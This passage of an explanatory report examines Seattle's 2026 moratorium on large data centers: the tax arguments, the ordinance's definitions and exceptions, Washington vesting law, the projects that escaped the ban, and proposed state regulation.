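### Tax revenue

The industry's main answer is that data centers pay a lot of tax. Josh Levi, president of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's national lobbying group, said data centers generated $1.8 billion in state and local tax revenue in Washington in 2023. Levi was asking Ferguson to veto a bill that repealed some of the industry's tax breaks, but Ferguson signed it.

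The $1.8 billion is a statewide total, and most of the state's large data centers are east of the Cascade Mountains, so it is weak evidence about Seattle. Studies that total the taxes "generated" by data centers also usually count taxes paid by suppliers, and by workers when they spend their wages, along with what the data centers pay themselves.

A rough check suggests that this one does too. Front and Centered found almost $200 million in data center tax breaks reported for 2025. If these were mostly exemptions from sales tax, at 8 or 9 percent, the companies bought a little over $2 billion of equipment. Companies buying equipment on that scale seem unlikely to have paid $1.8 billion in taxes directly.

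Washington's Data Center Workgroup (2025) found that data centers have had a positive tax and economic impact on "certain" communities. According to MRSC, a nonprofit that advises the state's local governments, data centers reportedly pay about 75 percent of Quincy's property tax revenue. The city's property tax rate fell from $3.12 per thousand dollars of value in 2006, before the data centers came, to about 88 cents.

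A few huge buildings transformed the tax base of Quincy, a small farm town, but data centers are unlikely to do the same for Seattle. The city's taxable property is already worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so even a billion-dollar data center would hardly change a homeowner's tax bill. Tukwila is much smaller, so the revenue would matter more there, which gives it a reason to welcome projects that Seattle turns away.

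The state is also reducing the industry's tax breaks. The exemption for replacement equipment that it repealed in the spring was worth around $50 million a year, and Governor Ferguson now wants to end what he called "essentially the last tax break," worth $25 million. Sundberg asked the governor's office why these two amounts fall so far short of Front and Centered's $200 million figure and got no answer.

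Seattle could instead negotiate with each developer for local benefits such as money for a neighborhood or guaranteed construction jobs. The council planned to study such voluntary agreements during the moratorium year. Ben Jones of 350 Seattle was skeptical and told Sundberg that companies offer them "in lieu of tax or in lieu of the normal structures of enforcement."

### Objections to AI itself

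Much of the testimony was about layoffs and surveillance rather than the neighborhoods. Jacqueline Gordon, who works for a technology company, told councilmembers on a day off that AI had not made the job easier but had given managers an excuse to lay off hundreds of people. Another speaker called data centers "Mass Surveillance Centers." Sutton told Sundberg that people should oppose "billionaire-controlled AI" that exists to watch and manipulate them.

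A dry cooling system or a quieter fan would not address these objections. Keeping the building out of Seattle would not do much either, because the same servers could run in Quincy or Virginia and deliver the same software to the same offices. The city can set rules for water, noise and exhaust, but it has little power over what companies do with AI.

The two kinds of objection are connected because councilmembers have to weigh a data center's drawbacks against its usefulness, which depends on what the servers do. One speaker, Emily Johnson, objected to a line in the draft moratorium saying that data centers help the economy by giving businesses storage and computing power. Johnson said that newer centers exist mainly to run large language models, and that few of AI's valuable uses in science and medicine depend on those models. This is too sweeping, since scientists now use language models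 a great deal, and nobody knew what the five Seattle centers would run. But residents have less reason to put up with a center's generators if they don't want its main product.

DataBank's representatives told the Emerald that people worried about water and energy should "ban AI, not data centers." Englert called this "deflection." AI centers do use more resources, Englert said, but the industry brings them up to draw attention away from the growth of data centers as a whole.

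Councilmembers focused mostly on local effects. Juarez mentioned mental health and job losses, but also said that the council would not want businesses to think "that we are not interested in AI." The resolution Juarez sponsored directs city departments to study the electrical grid, water use, utility rates, land use, local jobs and public health, according to the Seattle City Council.

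## How the letters led to a moratorium

Mayor Wilson first raised the idea of a moratorium on April 17, the day after the form letter went online. In a statement to Krieg, she wrote that her staff were looking at long-term policies, "including exploring a moratorium on siting new centers." She posted the same words on Facebook the next day, GeekWire reported.

This was a soft commitment, and only the council could pass a ban. Lin and Rinck told Krieg that they were in the early stages of exploring one. Council President Joy Hollingsworth wrote that the city should protect its ratepayers while it studied the effects of data centers. On April 21 it still wasn't clear who would write a bill.

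By April 30, three council members had volunteered to sponsor legislation. Lin would sponsor the moratorium with Hollingsworth, and Juarez would sponsor a resolution ordering studies. Jones told Krieg that the members were "competing for credit" and took this as a sign of how popular the idea had become.

The next day the Seattle Mayor's Office listed its own four steps. Two dealt with utility rates, and the others were to lobby for state regulation in the 2027 legislative session and to write a report on the economic effects of data centers, including where they would probably go if Seattle restricted them permanently. The mayor's office expected the moratorium to cover new or expanded centers of 10 megawatts or more, half the threshold the council eventually chose.

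### The bill in committee

Lin's bill reached the council on May 19, and the Land Use and Sustainability Committee discussed it the next morning. Thirty-nine people had signed up to speak, so each got one minute. Many had come about an unrelated bill on environmental appeals, but those who talked about data centers wanted the moratorium. According to the Seattle City Council transcript, one man thought even that was too hopeful and warned against "the foolish idea" that regulation could solve the problem, saying the companies would break the rules and ask for forgiveness later.

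The councilmembers mostly asked what a data center was. Eric McConaghy, of the council's staff, compared the term to hearing that a neighbor has a dog, which tells you very little about its size. Lin said that the bill's threshold came from a 20-megawatt definition in a state proposal, and that sharing a definition would make it easier to work with other cities and the state. He expected the permanent rules to use different definitions. Rinck said one reason to pause was that many of her questions from an earlier meeting still had no answers.

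The committee amended the bill on June 3 and approved it 5-0, according to Seattle City Council's *Ordinance 127447* (2026). Before the full council voted on June 9, more than 50 people testified, and GeekWire reported that none spoke in favor of data centers. Some wanted a permanent ban, including members of the congressional campaign of Kshama Sawant, a socialist former councilmember. The council passed the bill 9-0, and Wilson signed it on June 11, eight weeks after the form letter went online.

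### What the ordinance bars

Ordinance 127447 defines a data center as a facility that is used primarily to house computer and networking equipment and to store and process data, has a capacity of more than 20 MVA, and generally needs an uninterruptible power supply and supporting equipment such as cooling and backup power. The moratorium therefore doesn't apply to server buildings with a capacity of 20 MVA or less.

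For anything larger, the City of Seattle may not accept, process or approve an application to build a data center, expand one or convert a building into one. The ban covers every zone in the city and includes "accessory" uses, so a company can't avoid it by putting a 30 MVA server hall inside an office tower and calling the tower an office building.

Until then, the city's land use applications did not have to state how much electricity a building would need. The ordinance directs the Seattle Department of Construction and Inspections, which issues building permits, to require that figure in every application. Without that information, officials couldn't tell which projects were over the threshold.

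### Room for existing centers

The largest exception is for data centers that were already operating on June 11. Each may apply to add up to 20 MVA, even if the addition takes it over the threshold. A 5 MVA center could grow to 25 MVA during the moratorium, although nobody could apply to build a new one that size. The wording limits the size of each application but doesn't clearly prevent an operator from filing a second one.

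Lin's amendment added the exception. Krieg, in *Seattle Bans Construction Of New Large Scale Data Centers*, reported the journalist Adam Willems's "doomsday scenario", in which existing centers add 600 megawatts, far more than the five proposals combined. The amendment has the force of law because it is in the ordinance itself, not in the resolution, where Krieg placed it.

The 600 megawatts come from multiplying 20 by the city's usual count of 30 data centers. That count probably includes Tukwila, where the ordinance has no effect. Using the dozen or so centers that Data Center Map shows in Seattle, the maximum is about 240 megawatts. (KIRO 7's *Seattle City Council holds public hearing on future of AI data centers* (2026) gives a count of 59 for Seattle, which would make the total even larger than Willems's, but probably takes in much of the surrounding region.)

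Even 240 megawatts is unlikely within a year. Most of these centers are small and downtown, where space is scarce, and an operator adding 10 MVA or more now has to pay City Light's new data center rates and wait for the power. But one or two large expansions are quite possible, and the moratorium would not stop them.

### The emergency and the 365 days

The emergency declaration put the ban into effect immediately and let the council skip the usual environmental review. The ordinance justifies this by citing "an imminent threat to public health and safety."

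That is strong language for five projects whose developers had not filed any applications. The better justification was the risk that developers would rush to file. Digital Realty applied for a downtown data center 11 days before the vote, and a slower process would have given others time to do the same.

The moratorium lasts 365 days, until June 11, 2027. State law normally limits such moratoriums to six months, but allows a year if the city adopts a work plan for the studies it needs. The council's press releases mention one possible six-month extension, but the ordinance allows "one or more," so the moratorium could last beyond 18 months if the council keeps renewing it.

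The work plan has four main parts:

| Due | Department | Task |
|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2026 | Seattle City Light | Policies and rates that keep data centers from raising other customers' electricity bills |
| October 30, 2026 | Seattle Public Utilities | The same for water bills |
| January 2027 | Construction and Inspections | Zoning and building standards, for a council vote by March |
| February 1, 2027 | Office of Sustainability and Environment | A framework for what data centers should contribute to the community |

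The zoning study must cover minimum distances between data centers and separate rules for large and small ones. The subjects for the community framework include noise limits, limits on fossil fuels for backup generators, labor standards, and independently checked public reports of water and energy use. The framework may also include requests that developers contribute to affordable housing, daycare or systems that use waste heat.

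### The resolution

On June 9, the council also unanimously adopted Juarez's Resolution 32204. In it, the council sets out its policy and asks the mayor and city departments for studies on subjects ranging from the electrical grid to public health, but doesn't bar anything. The draft included "community well-being" among those subjects, according to the Seattle City Council. Under the draft, the council also intended to create a separate rate class for large data centers.

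Much of this overlaps with the work plan, but the resolution is broader. Councilmember Bob Kettle added a study of how much government, healthcare and education rely on existing data centers. Kettle came closest to defending the industry on June 9, GeekWire reported, when he distinguished "traditional data centers" from the enormous ones built for AI. He said one downtown center heats half a dozen nearby buildings and supports the city's first responders.

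The council's stated goal is to reduce the harm from data centers and "enhance beneficial impacts," which assumes that some will be built. People who hoped the studies would lead directly to a permanent ban therefore had reason to worry from the start.

### What the campaign won and lost

The campaign's main demand, made in its form letter, was a moratorium on data center construction in Seattle. The council passed one with no votes against it. The moratorium's threshold is low enough to stop both remaining SoDo inquiries.

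The campaign may also have won a change to the work plan. In May, GeekWire and Sundberg both described the community framework as a plan for voluntary agreements, which Jones criticized. The version that passed allows the city to make some of the commitments a condition of a permit where it has the legal power, though commitments can still be voluntary. It also names the groups that departments should consult, including labor unions, environmental organizations, tribes, neighborhood groups and the industry, but gives none of them a vote.

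The expansion exception was the clearest loss. Jones told Krieg that it "invalidates a large amount of what this moratorium was meant to accomplish." That seems too harsh, since the moratorium does stop the kind of giant new center that set off the protests, which was its purpose. But the bill was also meant to restrict expansion, and the exception removed much of that restriction.

The campaigners also failed to get the line about economic growth that Emily Johnson had criticized on May 20 removed from the ordinance. Redfield objected to it at the same meeting, pointing to forecasts that AI companies would fall far short of the revenue they need, and asked whether the city should tie its energy and water systems to an industry that might go bust. The line has no legal effect on what developers can build, but a lawyer for the industry might someday quote it.

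### How much the letters mattered

Officials gave the public much of the credit. In its June 9 announcement, the Seattle City Council said it was responding to "immense public outcry." Seattle City Light described thousands of emails and added, "That response prompted action." Jones told Sundberg that organizers had heard "over and over again" that the amount of public input was what motivated councilmembers.

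None of this is very strong evidence on its own. Politicians often say they listened, and an organizer has a motive to believe them. When KIRO 7 asked Lin what had spurred him to act, he cited the news that the companies had approached City Light, which he would have heard without any letters.

Some of the work had also begun earlier. Hollingsworth told Krieg in April that Juarez had been working on the issue for three months, and Juarez said on June 9 that she had been working on a bill before the news broke. Juarez chaired the committee that oversees City Light, which already had a large load policy waiting for the council, so her earlier work was more likely about rates and the studies that ended up in the resolution than about a moratorium.

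The council was also easy to persuade. Wilson and several councilmembers were sympathetic within days, and The Center Square reported in June that no member had broken with the mayor. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft runs a data center in Seattle, so a yes vote did not threaten either company's existing operations. The city also had many examples to follow. According to The Seattle Times' *Seattle passes moratorium on new data centers amid national backlash* (2026), Seattle was joining more than 70 cities and counties. GeekWire listed Indianapolis, which has more people than Seattle, among the cities that had already acted, although some reports called Seattle the largest to do so.

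The timing is the best evidence that the letters led to the moratorium. The mayor first mentioned a moratorium a week after Kim's story and one day after the campaign asked for one. Thirteen days later, three councilmembers had agreed to sponsor it. Jones said this was "much faster than council normally moves," and the form letter is the most obvious reason for the speed.

The letters most likely influenced the city's choice of an immediate ban and how quickly it passed. The city would probably have regulated data centers without them, since City Light's new rates were coming anyway and some kind of study probably was too. The letters had much less influence over the details. The threshold came from a state bill, the expansion exception protected existing users, and a form letter with one simple demand could not have settled either question.

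### Is the pause worth having?

Joe Nguyen, who heads the Seattle Metropolitan Chamber of Commerce, told Axios that the city's data center policies risked being "more symbolic than they are functional." Nguyen argued that the projects would move elsewhere and that companies could see the ban as "another attack on the technology industry."

In August, the Seattle Times published an opinion piece that makes the fullest case against the moratorium. It argues that Seattle is giving up benefits and points to Quincy, where the poverty rate has roughly halved over the past decade. The ten largest taxpayers in Quincy's county, seven of them data centers, paid $54 million in taxes in 2025. The piece also cites a Brookings analysis of 93 counties that got their first large data center between 2008 and 2024. Private employment in those counties rose by 4 to 5 percent over five or six years.

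As with Quincy's property taxes, these figures are a poor guide to a city as big as Seattle. Even the full $54 million would be less than 1 percent of the city's annual budget of more than $8 billion. A 4 percent rise in private employment in Seattle's county would mean around 50,000 jobs, which no group of data centers could plausibly create.

The essay argues, even less convincingly, that distance from data centers will make AI tools slower for Seattle's schools and clinics. Quincy is about 120 miles from Seattle, and a signal in a fiber-optic cable can make the round trip in two to four milliseconds. A language model usually takes far longer to generate its answer.

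The essay is more persuasive about the alternatives to a moratorium. It says that the council's concerns are legitimate but that each has its own remedy, such as full-cost electricity rates, water standards and noise rules. It adds that the city could do its studies without stopping applications. Other places have tried this approach, including Anchorage, Alaska, which now limits data centers to commercial and industrial zones and makes developers show that the utilities can serve them, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

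The supporters' best reply is that Seattle didn't have those remedies ready. Lin told KIRO 7 that the zoning code had no definition of a data center, and called the situation "the Wild West." Without a pause, developers could have used vesting to avoid noise and water rules that the city was still writing. The argument is weaker for electricity costs, since the council adopted City Light's new rates only five weeks after the moratorium took effect. The city still needs the time to write rules for noise, generators and the location of the buildings.

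The critics' two main complaints, that the ban is symbolic and that it drives away valuable investment, are also hard to reconcile. GeekWire's April opinion piece argued that large data centers would never have come to Seattle because it is too expensive. If so, the ban costs the city almost no investment. The first complaint is probably closer to the truth. As far as anyone knows, the moratorium has held up only two preliminary inquiries in SoDo, and their developers can come back in a year or two.

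Nguyen's point about projects moving is partly right. A developer who can't build in SoDo can put the same load on the same grid from Tukwila, a few miles south. City Light's new policy would make that developer pay for the power, but it doesn't address noise or exhaust. Redfield and Jones want a county-wide law because they worry developers will do this. The state regulations that Governor Ferguson proposed on November 30 would apply statewide.

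Juarez made the charge of hostility to the industry easier to believe on June 9, when she drew cheers by saying she would halt AI and data center development entirely if she could. Her colleagues were more careful. Axios reported that Lin said at a meeting in May that he didn't expect "a permanent ban on all data centers." Hollingsworth later said the city was not trying to hinder growth. When a Google representative described the company's goal of replenishing more water than it uses, Lin told FOX 13 Seattle that a company willing to make that commitment voluntarily should have no concern about a requirement.

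### The July hearing and the work plan

The council held its required public hearing on July 15 and took no vote. KIRO 7 described the hearing as part of a decision on whether to extend the moratorium, but the moratorium still had almost 11 months left.

Nearly every speaker wanted the restrictions to stay. One said the city should ban data centers unless they pay for new renewable power and grid improvements. Another wanted residents to help decide how much data center capacity the city needs. A third said large data centers might not fit the city's climate goals, and that officials should be willing to reach that conclusion. By then, the campaigners had shifted their attention from getting a pause to what should replace it.

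They had seen this stage go badly before. In 2022, the city set up a task force to find new taxes. According to Krieg, whose reporting openly favors the activists, the head of the Chamber of Commerce slowed it down and weakened its report, and the council then passed none of the taxes. Jones wanted any similar group on data centers to include workers and environmental experts. The campaign also expected to lose its most outspoken ally, Juarez, an appointee who was due to leave the council after the November election.

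City Light's large load policy, which the council adopted in July, covers the electricity part of the work plan. It is unclear whether Seattle Public Utilities delivered its water proposal by October 30. The zoning rules, which will decide whether and where large data centers can open in Seattle, are due in January.

If the council votes on the permanent zoning rules in March as planned, about three months will remain before the moratorium expires, but an appeal could use up that time. Permanent zoning rules normally need the environmental review that the emergency ordinance skipped, and under the rules in force in May, anyone with a plausible claim of harm could challenge such a review before the city's hearing examiner. Council staff told the council committee that the examiner dismisses most of these appeals within a few months. When the examiner hears a case in full and upholds the city,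 the case takes 285 days on average. The bill that drew many of the speakers on May 20 would abolish these appeals.

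## Projects that went ahead and the campaign after June

Two large data centers entered Seattle's permit process shortly before the moratorium took effect, and the ban doesn't apply to them. One would replace an arts venue downtown, and the other would be in SoDo. Krieg, citing The Seattle Times, reported in October that together they would add nearly 100 megawatts to the city's peak demand. They can go ahead because Washington protects developers from new zoning laws at an earlier stage than most states do.

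### Which filing counts

In most states, a developer is safe from a new zoning law only after getting a permit and doing substantial work based on it. In Washington, a 1958 state supreme court decision protects the developer from the time of the permit application. MRSC's *Vested Rights*, a legal guide for the state's local governments, gives the courts' reason: "Society suffers if property owners cannot plan developments with reasonable certainty."

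The legislature has since written the rule into statute. In *Potala Village Kirkland, LLC v. City of Kirkland* (Cox, 2014), a state appeals court explained that a project vests when the developer files a "valid and fully complete building permit application." The developer had applied for a shoreline permit but not a building permit, so it had no right to build under the old zoning.

A complete building permit application for a large structure needs detailed drawings, which can take many months to prepare. Less than eight weeks passed between the mayor's first mention of a moratorium and the council's vote, so few developers could have met the state's standard in time.

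Seattle's code offers a quicker way for a project to vest, or lock in the land use rules that apply to it. According to *Request to Elect a Later Land Use Code Vesting Date*, a 2019 form from the Seattle Department of Construction and Inspections, a project that goes through design review, in which the city examines a building's appearance and fit with its surroundings, can vest on the day the developer submits the first design package. Otherwise, a project vests when the developer files a complete building permit application or when the city publishes its decision on the land use permit, whichever comes first. In *Erickson & Associates v. McLerran* (1994), a dispute over an older version of Seattle's rule, the state supreme court said cities were free to design such schemes.

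Reports on the two projects don't identify which filing protected them. The downtown project's was more likely an early design package, because the company submitted renderings in May and was still working out how much power the building would need.

At first it was unclear whether the downtown project would be exempt. The ordinance bars the city from accepting, processing or approving applications, which on its face would freeze those already filed. GeekWire wrote on the day of the vote that permitting officials, and possibly the courts, would have to settle the matter. But a city ordinance can't override a state statute, and KIRO 7's *Data center planned for downtown Seattle in spite of looming moratorium* (2026) reports that the permitting department had already told the station the project could proceed if its paperwork came before the ban. Krieg's October article treats the question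 as settled in the developers' favor.

The same body of law explains why the council declared an emergency. In a 1984 case against Tukwila, a court held that developers can vest under the old rules until a zoning change takes effect, even if the city has already passed it. Ordinary Seattle ordinances take effect about a month after the mayor signs them, so without the emergency declaration, developers would have had that month to file under the old rules.

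### What vesting doesn't protect

Vesting covers zoning and other land use rules. According to MRSC, the courts have refused to extend it to impact fees or utility connection charges. A developer also can't combine the convenient parts of the old and new rules.

Electricity prices have even less to do with land use than connection charges do, so both projects will probably have to follow City Light's new data center policy and pay the full cost of new power. Digital Realty, the downtown developer, probably has not locked in the old terms, because in June it did not yet know how much power it wanted.

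The projects are therefore exempt from the ban but still subject to the city's main response to the campaign's warning about household bills. The zoning rules on noise, exhaust and choice of site, due in 2027, will come too late to apply to them.

### 301 Virginia Street

Digital Realty, a real estate trust based in Austin, Texas, has more than 300 data centers worldwide. It submitted its filings for 301 Virginia Street on May 29, five days before the council's land use committee approved the moratorium. GeekWire reported that the company wants to demolish a former Bed Bath & Beyond store and build a six-story building with a data center on four floors and a laboratory, offices and shops in the rest. *Digital Realty Plans New Data Center in Seattle, Washington* (Oladimeji, 2026) gives its size as 58,000 square feet and 2027 as the expected start of demolition and construction.

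The idea for the project was older than the moratorium, though the filing date makes it look like a rush to beat the ban, and the timing may well have been deliberate. *Why the new Bed Bath & Beyond data center plan* (2026), from the city's business newspaper, Seattle DJC, calls it "also an old plan" and describes the filing as a proposal to alter an underground data center that already exists on the block.

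The moratorium lets a data center that was operating on June 11 add up to 20 MVA. Digital Realty would not have needed to hurry to vest its project if the new building stayed within that limit and the city accepted it as an expansion of the existing center. Krieg says the planned building is large enough for the moratorium to have blocked it, so it presumably needs more than 20 MVA.

The store's current tenant is Cannonball Arts, a contemporary art and music venue run by the producers of Bumbershoot, Seattle's long-running arts festival. One resident, Candice McGarvey, asked KIRO 7, "Could we find a place for the arts?" The venue might not have stayed long anyway. Seattle DJC's *Proposed 301 Virginia data center gains more detail, with public meeting ahead* (2026) describes it as an interim tenant on a short lease from Clise Properties, which owns the whole block.

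A company spokesperson told the Puget Sound Business Journal that the project would be "a highly connected, network-dense facility, not an AI data center." In a network-dense building, many internet and cloud companies place their equipment together to exchange data directly. Such buildings need to be close to existing network hubs, and Digital Realty already runs one a few blocks away, in the Westin Building. The location is a good reason to believe the statement, because a developer planning to train large AI models would gain little from being downtown and would pay far more for the land.

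Still, the statement describes the company's intentions and doesn't limit what its customers may do. Digital Realty would rent out space, and a tenant could use its servers to run a chatbot as easily as to store hospital records. The distinction also has no legal effect under the moratorium, because the ordinance defines data centers by function and electrical capacity, whether or not they run AI.

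Clise and Digital Realty, the partners in the Westin Building's waste heat system, are also the landowner and developer at 301 Virginia. Neither is known to have promised to connect the new building to the system, but the city could reasonably ask them to.

### The SoDo project

Krieg describes the second project only as a nine-story data center in SoDo. It is almost certainly the one proposed by the investment firm Carlyle Group at 3625 First Avenue South, just south of the Spokane Street Viaduct. Carlyle paid $22 million for the 4.6-acre property about five years ago, when it was a cold-storage site, and later tore down the buildings. Miller reported in April that a broker has since offered the land as yard space.

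The first plan, which the engineering firm PacLand filed in the last week of April, was for a four-story data center of 266,000 to 320,000 square feet. By June 22, Miller reported, it had almost doubled in size. Going from four stories to nine would fit that growth. (The main building at Starbucks' headquarters, also in SoDo, has nine stories and is the subject of a data center proposal too, but that one is too small to have needed protection from the ban.)

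When PacLand filed, the mayor had been talking about a moratorium for more than a week, and councilmembers were about to announce one. Miller said at the time that filing early could be a way to avoid a moratorium or prepare a legal challenge to it.

If the larger design reached the city after June 11, opponents might argue that it amounts to a new application, which the city is not allowed to accept. In a 1997 case about dividing land, the state supreme court held that an application gives the developer the right to build what the application disclosed. Miller reported the doubling 11 days after the ban took effect, though Carlyle may have revised the plan earlier. No one appears to have made the new-application argument, and Krieg's October article says the nine-story version can go ahead.

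Neil Patel's warning that data centers displace jobs barely applies to this site, because the buildings there are already gone. Exhaust and noise are a bigger concern, since the site is in the part of the city that already has the most industry.

### Nearly 100 megawatts

The two projects' combined demand is about a quarter of the 369 megawatts in the five original inquiries, and about 5 percent of the city's winter peak. Krieg doesn't give a separate figure for each. The downtown building must need more than about 20 megawatts for the moratorium to have covered it, so the SoDo project must need less than about 80.

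A comparison with the projects the ban did stop is less favorable to the council. Three projects remained in late May, two in SoDo and one in Tukwila. The two SoDo inquiries were for a total of between 129 and 195 megawatts, depending on which of the three projects was the one in Tukwila.

| Project | Company | Maximum demand | Under the moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two SoDo inquiries | Equinix, Prologis | 129 to 195 MW together | Blocked |
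| 301 Virginia Street | Digital Realty | More than about 20 MW | Can proceed |
| 3625 First Avenue South | Carlyle | Less than about 80 MW | Can proceed |
| Starbucks Center | Colossus | Less than 20 MW | Below the threshold |

The moratorium therefore blocks more megawatts than it missed, but the projects it blocks were only inquiries. The two it missed, from Carlyle and Digital Realty, had reached the permit process, and the companies had spent money on designs, so these projects were more likely to be built. They will probably be the first large data centers to advance in Seattle. Nobody had told the public about either one when the letter campaign against five other data centers began.

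### Below the threshold

Developers can still propose new data centers of up to 20 MVA. By mid-June, Colossus Data Center Advisors was connected with a plan to put one in the Starbucks Center, the company's headquarters. It would take up 20,000 square feet in a six-story building at the southern end of the complex and 25,600 square feet in the main building, according to Baxtel's *20MW Data Center Proposed for Starbucks’ Seattle HQ in Washington*. Some of that space may be an Amazon Fresh grocery store that closed in 2024, judging from Seattle DJC's *‘Small-scale' data center proposed at Starbucks HQ in SoDo* (2026).

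The building's owners called the filing a feasibility study and said they had no tenant, so the data center may never be built. At just under 20 megawatts, it would count as "small" under the ordinance, yet it would be about three times the size of a typical center in the Tukwila park and large enough to be charged City Light's new data center rates.

### The October meeting

350 Seattle turned to the city's permit process to fight the downtown project. Vesting doesn't exempt a project from review under the State Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to examine a project's effects before approving it. If SDCI decides the effects are likely to be significant, it can require an environmental impact statement, which often takes a year or more. It can also attach conditions to the permit, such as limits on noise.

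Seattle DJC's *Meeting on data center downtown* (2026) reported on October 5 that SDCI had scheduled a public meeting for later that month. Krieg gave the time as 5 p.m. on "Tuesday Oct. 17," but October 17 was a Saturday. The meeting was most likely on the evening of Tuesday, October 20, because the article went online that morning and urged readers to join a remote session on Tuesday.

The city may hold a meeting on a project if it has broad public significance or if at least 50 people ask for one during the comment period, according to the City of Seattle's *Comment on a Project*. A group that had sent the council so many emails in April could easily have collected 50 requests.

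The methods that worked in April are poorly suited to a permit. Councilmembers can change the law because many people ask them to, while permitting staff have to apply the law as it stands. The City of Seattle tells residents that repeated comments on one topic won't necessarily have more influence, and that speaking at a meeting carries no more weight than writing. Staff can consider only matters within the scope of their review, so they can consider a comment about how generator exhaust would reach nearby apartments, but not one saying that AI destroys jobs, however many people agree with it.

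Krieg wrote that 350 Seattle hoped to "stop, slow, or mitigate" the harm from the projects. Mitigation is the most realistic of these goals because the city can require quieter fans or cleaner generators without refusing a permit. Delay may achieve less than it seems, because Digital Realty didn't plan to begin demolition until 2027 anyway and a vested project remains subject to the old rules however long the review lasts. A long delay could still raise the company's costs enough to make it reconsider.

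By early December, SDCI was not known to have ruled on the project. If it approves the land use permit, opponents can appeal to the city's hearing examiner.

### From Seattle to the suburbs

From the start, the campaign had been about more than Seattle's zoning. On the day of the vote, WA-AIR presented its People's AI Bill of Rights outside City Hall, shifting the network's attention from data centers to AI. The shift made sense because many speakers had come to the hearings to talk about layoffs and surveillance. It was also harder to act on AI, because a city has little say over it.

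Moratoriums on data centers also spread to suburbs south of Seattle, including Federal Way and Burien. Burien's matters more to City Light's customers because the utility serves part of the city, and Boulevard Park, one of the five original locations, is partly within Burien's limits. The moratorium there blocks data centers in part of the area where a developer could use Seattle's power without following Seattle's building rules.

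Tukwila is the larger gap because one of the remaining inquiries is there. The county-wide ordinance that Jones and Redfield wanted would not apply there, since King County's zoning covers only land outside city limits. Tukwila would have to pass its own ban and give up the tax revenue. Only the state can set rules for every city.

### House Bill 2515

The legislature had already tried to write such rules in early 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, House Bill 2515 would have required data centers to pay the costs they impose on the electric grid, adopt plans for cutting their power use when supplies are short, and publish sustainability reports. City Light later set similar terms for its own large customers. The bill would have extended such protections to people served by other utilities, which might have less reason than City Light to demand them.

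The bill failed in the Senate in March, after what Sundberg calls intense lobbying by Amazon and Microsoft. Both companies had much more at stake statewide than in Seattle. Microsoft has more than 20 buildings in Quincy, so a law that raised power costs there would affect its existing business.

Timing also hurt the bill. Washington's legislature meets for only 60 days in even-numbered years, so opponents can defeat a proposal by delaying it for a few weeks. The session also ended about a month before Kim's story, so senators weighed the companies' objections before they could see from tens of thousands of letters how unpopular data centers could be. The next session opens in January 2027 and will last 105 days.

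### The governor's plan

On November 30, Governor Ferguson said he wanted Washington to adopt "the most comprehensive data center regulations in the entire United States." Representative Beth Doglio, who chairs the House committee on energy and the environment, and Senator Victoria Hunt are sponsoring the legislation. They had not finished writing it, but Sundberg reports that the ideas under discussion resemble House Bill 2515. Developers would have to pay for electricity without raising other customers' rates, report their electricity and water use, and help the state meet its clean energy goals.

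One idea is for the state to prohibit nondisclosure agreements between developers and public agencies about data center projects. Had such a ban been in place when the Seattle dispute began, City Light could not have promised to keep the four companies' names and sites secret, and the mayor might not have learned of the inquiries from a newspaper.

A coalition of environmental and economic justice groups is asking for a three-year statewide moratorium on all new data center construction. Ferguson and the two legislators did not propose a moratorium, but the groups say regulation alone won't protect the communities most at risk.

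The vesting rule also gives them a practical argument. Legislators will debate the governor's bill in public for months, and most new state laws take effect about 90 days after the session ends. Cities and counties might then need more time to change their codes. Developers can file applications throughout that period, as Digital Realty and Carlyle did in Seattle. But a moratorium would prevent this only if it took effect quickly, and it would have to pass the same legislature that rejected a milder bill in March.

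The case against a statewide moratorium is stronger than the case against one in Seattle. The Seattle Times' opinion piece against the city's ban relies heavily on the example of Quincy, where taxes from data centers have helped pay for a new high school, a hospital and a fire station. A statewide ban would apply to Quincy and to other small towns that want the same benefits. The Brookings analysis cited in the piece found that construction employment rose 11 percent in counties that got their first large data center. Some electricians and apprentices would lose that work during a three-year halt.

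The piece also says that rural data centers bring fiber-optic lines that local internet providers can share, citing a 165-mile route that Meta built across Indiana. It argues that AI's sudden swings in power use push companies to develop better electricity storage, which the grid could then use. Shared fiber is a real benefit for towns with poor internet service, though a state could pay for it directly. Better storage is a weak reason to oppose a pause in one state, because companies would keep building data centers and working on storage in the others.

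A statewide pause would address the objection that Seattle's ban only moves projects a few miles to Tukwila, but they could still move to Oregon. Regulation could also push projects there, but it is less likely to, because Oregon already makes some large data centers pay separate rates.

State rules might also affect the two projects that Seattle's moratorium did not cover. In 2016 the state supreme court held that vesting protects developers from rules a city adopts at its own discretion, but not from those the state requires it to adopt. The state requirement in that case concerned stormwater and covered projects that had already applied but had not begun construction by a certain date. If the legislature required cities to enforce water or noise standards for data centers in the same way, 301 Virginia Street and the SoDo project might have to meet them, provided that construction had not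 begun.
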